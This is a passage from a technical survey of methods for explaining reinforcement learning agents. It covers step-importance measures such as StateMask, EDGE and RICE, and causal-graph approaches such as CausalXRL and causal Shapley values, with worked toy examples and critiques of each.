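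$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The method then adds the states and actions around each important state to make a short clip that summarises the agent's play, as *TREX* describes. In Pong, every action leads to about the same expected return while the ball flies away, so the gap between the actions' expected returns is close to zero. The gap grows as the ball comes back.

The gap is different from the state's value. If an agent is certain to win, $V^{\pi}$ is high at every remaining step, even though its choices no longer matter.

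A weakness of the gap is that it depends on the worst action, no matter how unlikely an agent is to choose it. Suppose a state has ten actions, nine worth 1 and one worth 0. Its gap is 1, the same as if one action were worth 1 and the other nine were worth 0. The gap therefore doesn't distinguish a state where almost any action would do from one where only one would.

### Switching to another policy

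Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, compares the agent with a baseline policy chosen by the user. The agent follows its own policy $\pi_0$ until it first reaches a state $s^*$. From there it either continues with $\pi_0$ or switches to the baseline $\pi_1$ for the rest of the episode. The impact of $s^*$ is the difference between the two expected returns, measured from the start of the episode:

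$$I(s^*) = V_{\pi_0 \to \pi_0}(s_0) - V_{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(s_0)$$

To compute the impact, Lee uses occupancy frequencies, which are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state. He splits them into visits before and after the agent reaches $s^*$. He then multiplies each frequency by the reward for entering that state and sums the products to get the reward earned in each part. The reward earned before $s^*$ is the same for both policies and cancels out. The impact is therefore the difference between the two policies' values at $s^*$, discounted and weighted by the probability of reaching $s^*$.

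Lee prefers the impact to two simpler measures because of this weighting. One is the difference in $Q^{\pi_0}$ between the actions that the two policies would choose, which covers switching policies for a single step. The other is the difference between $V^{\pi_0}$ and $V^{\pi_1}$. Either can single out a state that the agent almost never reaches. Without discounting, if the two policies' values differ by 10 in a state that the agent reaches in one episode out of a hundred, the state's impact is only 0.1. The argument is convincing for a summary of the whole policy, but less so for one recorded episode, in which the agent did reach the state.

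Lee's algorithm requires the environment's transition probabilities and repeats its calculation for every state. Lee demonstrates it on a four-by-three grid and on blackjack, where both are feasible.

### Predicting the return of recorded episodes

*EDGE*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, collects episodes of a trained agent together with their final rewards, and fits a model that predicts the reward from the episode. It needs neither action-values nor access to the policy. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, turns the state and action at each step into an embedding, a short list of numbers. A second, small network produces an embedding of the whole episode.

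The embeddings then go into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns similar outputs to similar inputs. A function called a kernel defines how similar two inputs are. Guo and colleagues add two such processes together:

$$f = \alpha_t f_t + \alpha_e f_e$$

The kernel of $f_t$ compares individual time steps, both within an episode and across episodes, and the kernel of $f_e$ compares whole episodes. The result is one number $f^{(i)}_t$ for each step $t$ of episode $i$. A linear regression predicts the final reward from these numbers:

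$$y_i = \sum_t w_t f^{(i)}_t + \text{noise}$$

The weight $w_t$ is the importance of step $t$. When the outcome is a category, such as a win or a loss, the model has a set of weights for each category.

The basic version uses the same weights for all episodes, so step 40 counts as equally important in every game, whatever happens at that step. To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues look for steps in it that correlate strongly with the globally important ones. They also describe a variant in which a small network produces separate weights for each episode.

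AIRS, which Yu and colleagues developed for security applications in 2023, likewise models how an episode's final reward relates to its steps.

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, do without the actions as well. Their Deep State Identifier uses only video frames and returns. One network, the predictor, learns to predict the return from the frames. Another, the detector, gives each frame a score between 0 and 1, and multiplying the frames by their scores produces a partly blanked-out video. The detector's training has three aims:

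- the predictor should still predict the return correctly from the frames that remain;
- the scores should add up to as little as possible;
- the predictor should fail when it gets the opposite video, with the high-scoring frames blanked out.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. They labelled the critical frames by hand, choosing those just before the agent opened a door or picked up the key. With all three aims, the detector matched these labels with an F1-score of 80.3%, against 69.0% with the first aim alone. The labels reflect what people expect to be critical, so the score measures agreement with intuition, as the chess players' judgements did for SARFA. In Pong, Liu and colleagues forced random actions at the 30 top-scoring steps, and the agent's win rate fell by 77.7 points. Guo and colleagues had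 reported a fall of 65.5 points for EDGE.

How well a step predicts the outcome is only an indirect measure of its importance, because a step can reveal the outcome without deciding it. In a Pong game that the agent lost, EDGE marked the last few steps, in which the ball got past the paddle. Those steps predict the loss very well, but the agent cannot prevent the loss once the ball is out of reach. The decisive step may have come earlier, when the agent moved out of position.

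A predictor must also be trained on episodes with different returns. In the environment with the key, the trained agent always gets a return of 1, so a regression on its episodes could not identify which steps mattered. Liu and colleagues trained their grid-world detector on 1,000 successful episodes and 1,000 failures.

### Masking steps with random actions

Jacq, Ferret and colleagues took a different approach in 2022 with Lazy-MDPs, in which an agent learns when it needs to act and when it can leave the step to a default policy. Cheng and colleagues give the corresponding importance score, the lazy gap, as

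$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_a[Q(s,a)]$$

If the default policy picks actions uniformly at random, the lazy gap is the return an agent loses on average by acting at random for one step instead of taking the best action. The gap is 0.1 in the state where nine of the ten actions are worth 1, and 0.9 in the state where only one action works.

StateMask also uses random actions, but it measures their effect on the actual return instead of relying on action-values. It trains a mask network, which reads the state $s_t$ and outputs either $m_t = 0$ or $m_t = 1$. The agent's policy stays fixed. The action that reaches the environment is

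$$a_t \odot m_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } m_t = 0 \\ a_{\text{random}} & \text{if } m_t = 1 \end{cases}$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's own choice and $a_{\text{random}}$ is a uniform draw from the other actions. The draw never repeats the agent's own choice. After training, the importance of a state is the probability that the network leaves the agent's action alone.

Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the original agent's expected return, and $\eta(\theta)$ the expected return of the masked agent, where $\theta$ stands for the mask network's weights. The objective is to keep the two equal:

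$$\min_{\theta} \; \lvert \eta(\theta) - \eta(\pi) \rvert$$

The obvious way to train the mask is to raise the masked agent's return whenever it is below the original's and lower it whenever it is above. But an update can overshoot, the next can overshoot in the other direction, and training may never settle. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by limiting how far each update can go. If $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the current mask, a new mask brings the return at least as close to the target whenever

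$$\eta(\theta_{\text{old}}) \le \eta(\theta) \le 2\eta(\pi) - \eta(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose the original agent earns a return of 10 and the masked agent currently earns 8. Any return between 8 and 12 under a new mask is at least as close to 10 as the current return.

Each update therefore solves the following problem:

$$\begin{aligned} \max_{\theta}\; & L(\theta) \\ \text{subject to}\; & L(\theta) \le 2\eta(\pi) - \eta(\theta_{\text{old}}) - \delta, \\ & \mathbb{E}[m_t] \ge c, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\theta_{\text{old}} \,\Vert\, \theta)\big] \le \delta \end{aligned}$$

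$L(\theta)$ estimates the new masked agent's return from episodes played with the old mask. The estimate is reliable only if the two masks behave similarly, so the last constraint limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their outputs to a small number $\delta$. The sparsity constraint, which contains $c$, requires the network to mask at least a certain share of the steps. Without it, the network could preserve the return by never masking anything.

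In practice, a number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, enforces the limit on $L(\theta)$, and a bonus with weight $w$ replaces the sparsity constraint. Training goes as follows:

1. Run the original agent for 500 episodes to estimate $\eta(\pi)$, and set $\lambda$ to 0.
2. Run the masked agent and record the states, mask outputs and rewards.
3. Estimate the advantage of each mask output.
4. Update the mask network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm that keeps updates small. The update raises the masked agent's return if $\lambda$ is below 1 and lowers it if $\lambda$ is above 1. It also rewards masking, in proportion to $w$.
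5. Raise $\lambda$ if $L(\theta)$ exceeds its limit, lower it otherwise, and return to step 2.

Across ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals' by 0% to 15%, averaging 5.2%. The largest difference was in DouDizhu, a three-player card game. These figures are less informative than they seem because Cheng and colleagues set $w$ to 0 in five of the games, including Cart Pole, where the difference was 0%. A mask that never did anything would also produce a difference of 0%. In the two games where they varied $w$, a larger bonus led to more masking but hardly changed the rankings' scores on a fidelity test.

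StateMask often marked sensible steps. In a Connect 4 game that a half-trained agent lost, it rated the agent's second-to-last move as the most important. By the last move, no column could have saved the game. In a StarCraft II match that the agent won, it rated the early steps of building an army as critical, but not the last steps, when the opponent's army was already gone and the agent's units would attack automatically without orders.

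### The key and the door under each method

In the environment with the key, a uniformly random action at step 1 reduces the expected return to 0.5, because half the time the agent leaves the key, the lamp stays dark, and the agent does not push the door. A random action at step 2 leaves the return at 1, and one at step 3 reduces it to 0.5. StateMask's rule excludes the agent's own choice from the random draw, so with only two actions it always selects the opposite one, and the returns are 0, 1 and 0.

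For Lee's method, suppose that the baseline policy never takes the key and never pushes the door. The methods then score the three steps as follows:

| Measure | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap between best and worst action (HIGHLIGHTS) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gap between best and average action (Lazy-MDPs) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Return lost by switching to the baseline (Lee) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
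| Return lost under StateMask's rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Lee's method gives step 2 a score of 1 even though the action at step 2 has no effect. An agent that switches to the baseline at step 2 is still following it at step 3, and so fails to push the door. The score therefore covers everything the agent does from step 2 on and does not measure the importance of a single action.

### A simpler objective and its assumption

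Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, replace StateMask's objective with a simpler one. RICE continues an agent's training from its critical steps, and it uses a mask network to find them. The new objective is to maximise the masked agent's return, with a bonus $\alpha$ for each masked step:

$$R'(s_t,a_t) = R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, m_t$$

Ordinary PPO can optimise this without a Lagrange multiplier or an estimate of the original agent's return. In the environment with the key, masking only step 2 earns $1 + \alpha$, masking nothing earns 1, and masking all three steps earns $3\alpha$. Masking only step 2, which is the correct answer, is therefore optimal as long as $\alpha$ is below 0.5. With a larger bonus, masking everything earns more, even though it gives up the reward.

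Maximising the masked agent's return amounts to preserving the original's only if masking can never help. To rule that out, RICE assumes that a random action never has a positive advantage on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{random}}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \le 0 \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The masked agent's expected return minus the original agent's equals the expected sum of the discounted advantages, under $\pi$, of the masked agent's actions. The actions that the mask leaves unchanged have an average advantage of 0, and the random actions have an average advantage of at most 0 by assumption, so the masked agent's expected return cannot exceed the original's.

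In RICE, Cheng and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because a trained agent should do much better than a random one. But an agent can do better overall and still do worse in some states. Suppose that in one state the agent always picks an action worth 0.2 when the only other action is worth 0.8. A random action under StateMask's rule then has an advantage of 0.6. The simpler objective rewards the network for masking this step, which marks the step as unimportant even though the agent chose the worse action there.

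*StateMask*'s supplement tests this problem on sub-optimal agents in four games, using a mask trained with almost the same simplified objective, also with a bonus for masking. The masked agents did better than the originals, and in every game their returns differed more from the originals' than StateMask's did. In Breakthrough, a board game, the difference was 28.6%, compared with 12.9% for StateMask. The simplified mask also did worse on the fidelity test. *RICE* reports fidelity comparable to StateMask's on its own tasks, so the assumption may often hold well enough, but it is most likely to fail for agents that need further training.

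### Scoring the fidelity of a ranking

Guo and colleagues introduced the usual fidelity test for these methods. From an episode of $L$ steps, they take the top-ranked steps and find the longest unbroken run among them, with length $l$. They replay the episode up to the start of this run, take random actions until its end, and let the agent finish the game. If $d$ is the size of the change in reward and $d_{\max}$ the largest change possible, the score is

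$$\log\frac{d}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

*StateMask* and *RICE* use this form, where a higher score is better. Guo and colleagues used the opposite sign in *EDGE*, so a low score there means high fidelity.

In the environment with the key, $L = 3$ and $d_{\max} = 1$. If a method ranks step 1 first, then $l = 1$, and the score under StateMask's rule is $\log 1 - \log\frac{1}{3} \approx 1.10$. With a uniformly random action, the average change is 0.5 and the score falls to $\log 0.5 - \log\frac{1}{3} \approx 0.41$. If the method ranks step 2 first, the return does not change, so the score would require $\log 0$, which is undefined.

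This case is common when an episode ends in a plain win or loss, because the random actions often don't change the result. *RICE* uses the average change in reward as $d$, which avoids the problem unless the change is zero in every episode. *StateMask* describes averaging the scores of 500 episodes, which requires a rule for episodes whose reward doesn't change.

The score also depends on the length of the run. Taking random actions for 5% of an episode scores $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ if it causes 20% of the largest possible change. Taking them for 40% of the episode scores only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, even if it causes 80% of the largest possible change. A method that scatters its top steps can benefit from having a short run. In the environment with the key, the two important steps are not adjacent, so the test can check only one of them.

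### How StateMask compares

Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE, the lazy gap and a baseline called Value-max in ten games, ranging from Cart Pole and noughts and crosses to StarCraft II. They tested the top 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of steps. StateMask had the highest fidelity score in every game at every setting. It was well ahead of EDGE in DouDizhu and StarCraft II, which supports the view that EDGE's model works poorly on long episodes. StateMask also came first in four further tests on agents that had not finished training or that played badly.

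The comparison provides little evidence about HIGHLIGHTS. Cheng and colleagues cite it as a source for Value-max, but Value-max ranks steps by $V(s)$, not by the gap between action-values. In the environment with the key, $V(s)$ is the same at all three steps. The lazy gap was also at a disadvantage, because Cheng and colleagues had to approximate action-values for the agents that lacked them.

StateMask's training also resembles the test, since both measure how random actions change the return. A method trained on recorded episodes has no data on that effect. The result is good evidence that StateMask finds steps where random actions lower the return, but weaker evidence that it would rank first under another definition of importance.

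In a related experiment, Cheng and colleagues forced the agent to take random actions at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 84.9 percentage points with StateMask's ranking, 63.0 with EDGE's, 36.2 with the lazy gap's and 0.4 with Value-max's. In Kick-And-Defend, a penalty shoot-out between two simulated humanoids, it fell by nearly the same amount with StateMask's ranking (28.4 points) and the lazy gap's (28.3).

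### Important compared with what?

A random action is an arbitrary alternative, and for some agents a very strange one. Most of the StarCraft II agent's 165 actions are pointless at any given moment. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a game in which one humanoid tries to get past another, the runner controls its body with 17 continuous numbers, and drawing them all at random produces a spasm that no trained agent would choose.

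This affects which steps count as important. On an empty, straight road, a random turn of the wheel would put a car in the ditch, so a method based on random actions marks every step there as critical, although a driver would say there was nothing to decide. The same method may give a low score to a step where the agent chose the better of two good plans, if most of the other actions also lead to one of those plans.

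Lee's approach handles this better because the user can pick a baseline that represents a serious alternative, such as the policy that the new agent would replace. The scores depend on that choice, but the choice is explicit. Random actions are a reasonable default for finding where an agent is fragile, but they are less suitable for explaining why it preferred one sensible course of action to another.

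### Steps that matter only together

Suppose the agent can pick up the key at step 1 or step 2, and the trained agent does so at step 2 if it didn't at step 1. A random action at step 1 then doesn't change the outcome, and neither does one at step 2 when the agent already has the key. A method that changes one step at a time therefore gives both steps a score of 0, even though the agent has to take the key at one of them.

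StateMask partly avoids this problem because it can mask several steps in the same episode. Masking both step 1 and the second chance would lose the reward, so the mask network has to leave one of them unmasked. Either choice preserves the return equally well, so the explanation depends on which one training happens to find.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a different failure, in which StateMask may treat a serious mistake and a crucial recovery as equally unimportant. If replacing the mistake with a random action would raise the return by as much as replacing the recovery would lower it, masking both steps leaves the total unchanged. Changing one step at a time would reveal both.

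The Deep State Identifier's score for an action depends on what came before it. Liu and colleagues report that frames around the opening of an ordinary door scored an average of 80.7 out of 100 when the agent had the key, and 67.1 when it did not. Opening the locked door scored 87.6. However, the output is still a separate number for each frame, so it does not show which earlier step made the difference. The higher score with the key may also arise simply because an agent that has the key is more likely to succeed, which makes the frame a better predictor.

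### Explaining returns by kinds of behaviour

*TREX* also connects returns with parts of trajectories, but it doesn't measure the importance of individual steps. It explains agents with several objectives, such as a simulated cheetah that should run fast and save energy. The user sets the weight of each objective. The method records 25 episodes for each set of weights, cuts them into overlapping segments of 20 steps, and groups similar segments into clusters. One cluster might contain long leaps and another short strides.

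It then trains one surrogate policy on all the segments and further surrogates that each leave out one cluster. If $R^i$ is the full surrogate's return on objective $i$, and $R^i_c$ is the return of the surrogate trained without cluster $c$, the relative change is

$$\Delta R^i = \frac{R^i - R^i_c}{R^i}$$

For two objectives with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the cluster's score is $\lvert w_1 \Delta R^1 - w_2 \Delta R^2 \rvert$ (the paper prints $\Delta R^1$ twice, evidently by mistake). With both weights at 0.5, the score is 0.15 if leaving out the leaps lowers the return for speed by 20% and raises the return for saving energy by 10%. If both returns fall by 20%, the score is 0. *TREX* treats such a general decline as a possible sign of poor training data, not as evidence that the cluster shapes the trade-off.

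The method attributes changes in a surrogate's returns to a kind of behaviour in the data the surrogate was trained on. It never changes an action in an episode to see what happens, so leaps could get a high score even if the cheetah could have skipped any one of them without losing reward.

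## Learning a causal graph of the agent in its environment

In the environment with the key, the lamp and the door, StateMask's rule gives steps 1 and 3 the same importance but doesn't show how step 1 leads to step 3. Taking the key lights the lamp, the lit lamp makes the agent push the door, and the push earns a reward only because the agent holds the key. A causal graph represents such relations as arrows from causes to effects. Researchers use their knowledge of the environment to draw the arrows or estimate them from recorded play.

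### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its causes and from chance. The causes in a variable's equation are called its parents, and the graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model.

In the example, let $A_1$ be 1 if the agent takes the key at step 1, and let $K$ be 1 if it holds the key afterwards. $L$ is 1 if the lamp is lit, $D$ is 1 if the agent pushes the door, and $G$ is the return. The exogenous variable $W$ is 1 if the lamp works, which it always does in the first version of the environment. The equations are

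$$A_1 = 1, \qquad K = A_1, \qquad L = K W, \qquad D = L, \qquad G = K D$$

The equations for $A_1$ and $D$ describe the trained agent's policy, and the other three describe the environment. The action at step 2 has no effect, so it appears in none of them.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. Forcing the lamp to stay dark, written $\mathrm{do}(L=0)$, replaces $L = KW$ with $L = 0$ and leaves the other equations as they are. The agent still holds the key but does not move, so the return falls from 1 to 0. The lamp is therefore a cause of the return. It acts through the agent's policy, since the lock does not depend on the lamp. For an agent that looks at the key instead of the lamp, the equation for the door is $D = K$, and forcing the lamp to stay dark does not change the return.

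Recorded episodes could still suggest that the lamp matters to the key-reading agent. Suppose that researchers make it leave the key in half of its episodes. The lamp is then lit in exactly the episodes that earn a reward, because holding the key causes both. The key is therefore a confounder of the lamp and the return. The expected return for someone who sees the lamp differs from the expected return when someone forces the lamp:

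$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid L=l] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}[G \mid l,k]\,P(k \mid l), \qquad \mathbb{E}[G \mid \mathrm{do}(L=l)] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}[G \mid l,k]\,P(k)$$

An observer who sees a lit lamp can expect a return of 1, and one who sees a dark lamp can expect 0. Under an intervention on the lamp, the expected return is 0.5 whether the lamp is lit or dark. Episodes from the first version are not enough to calculate the 0.5, because they never combine the key with a dark lamp.

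Actions and rewards can have confounders too. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. If doctors give an aggressive treatment mainly to patients they sense are severely ill, the treated patients may do worse than untreated patients even though the treatment helps.

### Graphs drawn by experts

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, add the agent's actions to a structural causal model. In their action influence model, each arrow out of a variable belongs to an action, and a variable has a separate equation for each action that can change it. Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified StarCraft II with four actions and nine state variables. When the agent trains a soldier, the size of its army $N$ depends on its numbers of supply depots $S$ and barracks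 $B$:

$$N_{t+1} = F_{N,\text{train}}(S_t, B_t)$$

People who know the game draw the causal graph's arrows, and regression learns the equations while the agent trains. Each recorded step updates only the equations for the action the agent took.

The graph ends in the reward variables, which here are the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the method follows the arrows from that action to the reward variables. The depot makes a larger army possible, and the army destroys enemy units and buildings. If the chain is longer, the explanation includes only the first variable, the reward variables and the variables just before them, so as not to overwhelm the reader.

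Answering "why not build barracks?" requires a second chain, for the action the agent did not take. The method uses the equations to work out a state in which barracks would be the right choice, then reports how it differs from the actual state. In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent has one supply depot and the alternative state has three. The answer is that building a depot was more desirable because the agent needs more depots to reach its goal of destroying units and buildings.

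Madumal and colleagues also used the equations to predict the agent's next action. With linear regression, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II and 68.4% in Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. They were right only 56.9% of the time for a walking robot, because the model cannot handle its continuous actions accurately. The prediction rule assumes that the agent picks the action with the largest effect on the state, so a prediction may be wrong even when the equations are correct.

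A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), points out that the structural equations describe the environment, not the policy. They explain why an action would be a good idea, which may not be why the agent chose it. The extended method therefore fits a decision tree to the agent's recorded choices, with no more leaves than there are actions. To explain an action, it follows the tree to that action and keeps the variables on the path that are also on the action's causal chain. A recurrent network then predicts the "distal action", a later action that the current one makes possible. For example, an explanation of why the agent trained a soldier can add that this enables an attack.

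The tree predicted the agent's actions better than the structural equations did in all six test environments. In Cart Pole, accuracy rose from 86.0% with the best of three regression methods to 96.8%, but in Lunar Lander it rose only from 72.1% to 72.8%.

However, keeping only the variables on the action's causal chain can remove the reason for a choice. Pushing the door leads to an open door and a reward, and the lamp is not on that chain. The method would therefore discard the lamp, the only variable that the lamp-reading agent uses.

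### Finding the arrows with independence tests

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, find the arrows from data. Their arrows run from the state and action at one time step to the state and other outcomes at the next, so time settles every arrow's direction. They assume that variables at the same time step do not affect one another directly. An input $u_i$ is then a parent of an output $v_j$ if it still carries information about $v_j$ when one already knows all the other inputs, $u_{-i}$:

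$$u_i \to v_j \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of".

The resulting graph covers all actions at once, which is too coarse for explaining a single action. The number of barracks affects the size of the army when the agent trains soldiers, for example, but not when it builds a depot. A separate set of equations for each action, as in Madumal and colleagues' model, would be impossible with continuous actions such as an engine's throttle. Yu and colleagues instead train a network for each output that weights the output's parents according to the action. The weight of state variable $i$ is

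$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q)}{1 + \sum_{i'} \exp(k_{i'} \cdot q)}$$

The network computes the vector $q$ from the action, and the learned vector $k_i$ is the same in every state. If two parents have products $k_i \cdot q$ of 2 and −1, their weights are about 0.84 and 0.04, and the action itself gets about 0.11. Dropping the parents whose weight is below a threshold leaves the graph for that action.

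The method then explains an action by tracing its consequences over several steps, using either the steps that actually followed or steps simulated with the learned model and the agent's policy. It draws the arrows that apply to each step's action and highlights every path that ends in a reward. In Lunar Lander, the engines first changed the lander's speeds, which changed its angle and its distance from the target, and the rewards depend on both.

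Yu and colleagues tested the arrows in a small environment they built with misleading correlations and known dependencies. Their method recovered the true dependencies with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for learning a separate graph for each action and only 90.0% for weighting all the inputs without independence tests. In a StarCraft II task, leaving out the tests also produced false arrows, such as one implying that the number of supply depots increases on its own over time.

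This graph has no arrows into the agent's actions, so it describes the effects of the actions but not what leads the agent to choose them. In the key example, the chain for taking the key would run through the key to the reward and leave out the lamp, although the trained agent would not have pushed the door without the lamp.

### Estimating every effect with regression trees

CausalXRL, by Zhang and colleagues, mainly uses MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which a blue and a red side gather resources, build bases and barracks, and fight. The variables in the causal graph are quantities such as the number of units of a given type on each side, and the arrows describe how these quantities affect each other. Zhang and colleagues do not tie arrows to actions because they argue that doing so would reveal little in a strategy game, where many units act at once and each type can do only a few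 things.

The method replays episodes of the trained agent and records the variables whenever any of them changes. It then builds a global graph from all the records:

1. Calculate how much each variable changes from one record to the next, and standardise the numerical variables.
2. For every ordered pair of variables $j$ and $i$, fit a model $f_i$ that predicts the change in $i$ from the value of $j$ and the values $x$ of the remaining variables.
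3. Estimate the effect of $j$ on $i$ as $\tau_{ji} = f_i(1,x) - f_i(0,x)$. For a standardised variable, 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
4. Draw an arrow from $j$ to $i$ if the 95% interval of $\tau_{ji}$ excludes zero.

The models are Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which add up the predictions of many small trees. Fitting BART produces a range of plausible models instead of one, and this range provides the interval. The regressions also take less time than independence tests.

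A local graph explains a single recorded step with the same models. The method uses that step's values for $x$, recalculates every effect, keeps the arrows whose intervals exclude zero and labels each with its average effect. In one MicroRTS state, a positive arrow ran from blue barracks to blue ranged units, and a negative one from blue ranged units to red heavy units. An analyst could conclude that building barracks and then ranged units would help blue reduce red's heavy units. The graph also had negative arrows in both directions between blue's ranged and heavy units, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a trade-off in what to build. Such loops are possible because an arrow links one variable's present value to another's later change.

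A missing arrow is weak evidence that there is no effect, because widening the interval can remove arrows for real effects. When Zhang and colleagues widened it from 90% to 95%, five arrows disappeared from an example graph, including those from blue's base to blue's workers and from red's barracks to red's heavy units. Both effects are real, since the rules of the game let bases produce workers and barracks produce heavy units. At 99%, both arrows of the supposed trade-off between blue's ranged and heavy units disappeared as well.

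Zhang and colleagues include elapsed time among the variables because it can be a confounder. But as they write the algorithm, the remaining variables $x$ exclude the present value of $i$, which can also be a confounder. Suppose that blue builds ranged units whenever red has many heavy units. Red then also has more heavy units to lose, so blue's ranged units would correlate with red's losses even if other blue units did all the fighting.

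### Predicting actions from the graph

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the local graphs match the agent's behaviour by predicting each action from its parents in the graph. Each parent has its own BART model, and the final prediction gives more weight to parents with stronger arrows. They compared these predictions with those of a linear model and a decision tree that predict the action directly from the state. PongDuel is a version of Pong with two agents, and MicroRTS-Lite is a reduced MicroRTS.

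| Environment | Variables | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The decision tree was more accurate in Cart Pole, the simplest environment, and CausalXRL was more accurate in the other three. However, the test excluded steps at which the local graph had no arrow into the action, meaning the method had found no cause of the agent's choice.

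The comparison also does not show that the graph improves the predictions. BART combines many trees, so even without a causal graph it may predict better than a single tree. A BART model using all the features would have been a more informative baseline, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

More fundamentally, a graph can predict accurately even when its arrows are not causal. In the first version of the environment with the key, the key predicts the lamp-reading agent's push as well as the lamp does.

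### Causal Shapley values

A causal graph can also change an attribution. Causal Shapley values fill in missing features by intervention:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(X_C = x_C)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the agent's output and $x_C$ are the actual values of the features in the subset $C$. The method forces these features to $x_C$. Features that depend on them change accordingly, and all others vary as usual.

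Take the lamp-reading agent again, with the same reference states as before, half of them with the key and a lit lamp. With nothing forced, the agent pushes the door with probability 0.5. Giving it the key lights the lamp, so it always pushes. Lighting the lamp directly has the same result. The scores are therefore

$$\phi_{\text{key}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.25, \qquad \phi_{\text{lamp}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.25$$

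With independent draws, the key scored 0 and the lamp 0.5. These scores show which input the policy reads. The causal scores instead show what in the situation caused the push, so they credit the key for indirectly affecting the agent's action by lighting the lamp.

Drawing the missing features from matching reference states also gave 0.25 each, but those scores reflect only that the key and the lamp go together. The difference becomes visible with the agent that reads the key:

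| How the method fills in missing features | Lamp-reading agent (key, lamp) | Key-reading agent (key, lamp) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| Matching reference states | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Intervention on the causal graph | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |

Lighting the lamp does not give the agent a key, so the lamp has no effect on the key-reading agent, and the lamp's causal score is 0.

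*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares causal Shapley values with KernelSHAP, which draws missing features independently. The agent controls a real robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The agent receives eight numbers as input: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the gripper's horizontal and vertical distance from the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. The joint angles determine the gripper's position, so they also affect the distances.

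The software requires a causal ordering of the features instead of a full graph. Remman and colleagues put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper's opening and its two distances, and finally the lever's current angle. They examined three moments, in which the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever. Causal Shapley values generally gave the joint angles higher scores and the distances lower scores than KernelSHAP did. During the pull, the distances made up more than half of KernelSHAP's total for three of the agent's four actions.

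Remman and colleagues argue that the causal scores agree better with human intuition, since the agent controls the joints directly. But the method tends to move credit towards features that come early in the ordering, which the researchers chose, so the agreement is partly a result of that choice. They also did not test whether the scores help people understand the arm.

The ordering also includes causal relations that do not exist. It places the target angle before the other features, although the target angle affects none of them, and it treats the joint angles as causes of the gripper's opening. Remman and colleagues acknowledge both problems, which come from the software. At the moment of the grasp, the lever's current angle had the lowest causal scores overall, although the researchers expected it to matter a great deal. A likely reason is that the ordering treats the lever's angle as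 an effect of the arm's position, which is wrong before the arm has moved the lever.

### When a learned arrow is causal

Learning causal arrows from recorded play requires assumptions that researchers cannot fully check against the recordings. One is that the variables include every common cause. Researchers can often meet this condition when estimating the effect of an agent's action on its return, because they can record everything the policy network receives. It is much harder to meet when the variables are summaries such as unit counts. Zhang and colleagues assume that their variables include everything relevant, but the MicroRTS agent reads a 16-by-16 map with 27 features for each cell. The counts leave out the position of an enemy army, which could affect both what the agent builds and which units it loses next.

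Someone also has to supply suitable variables. Yu and colleagues, who reduced hundreds of StarCraft II observations to six quantities, such as money and the number of workers, call this requirement a weakness of their method. Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure in which experts propose variables independently, discuss their disagreements while viewing the same replay, and then vote. This makes it less likely that one researcher will overlook an important variable, but the group can still miss a common cause.

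The recordings must also contain enough variation. In the StarCraft II task, Yu and colleagues' graph had no arrow from workers to money, although workers gather the minerals that provide it. They explain that the agent had explored building more workers too little to reveal the effect. In Lunar Lander, the graph had no arrow into the variable for whether the lander had come to rest. Yu and colleagues infer that coming to rest was not an important consideration in the policy, but the missing arrow does not support this inference because, as they note, there were too few opportunities under the policy to discover what causes the lander to come to rest.

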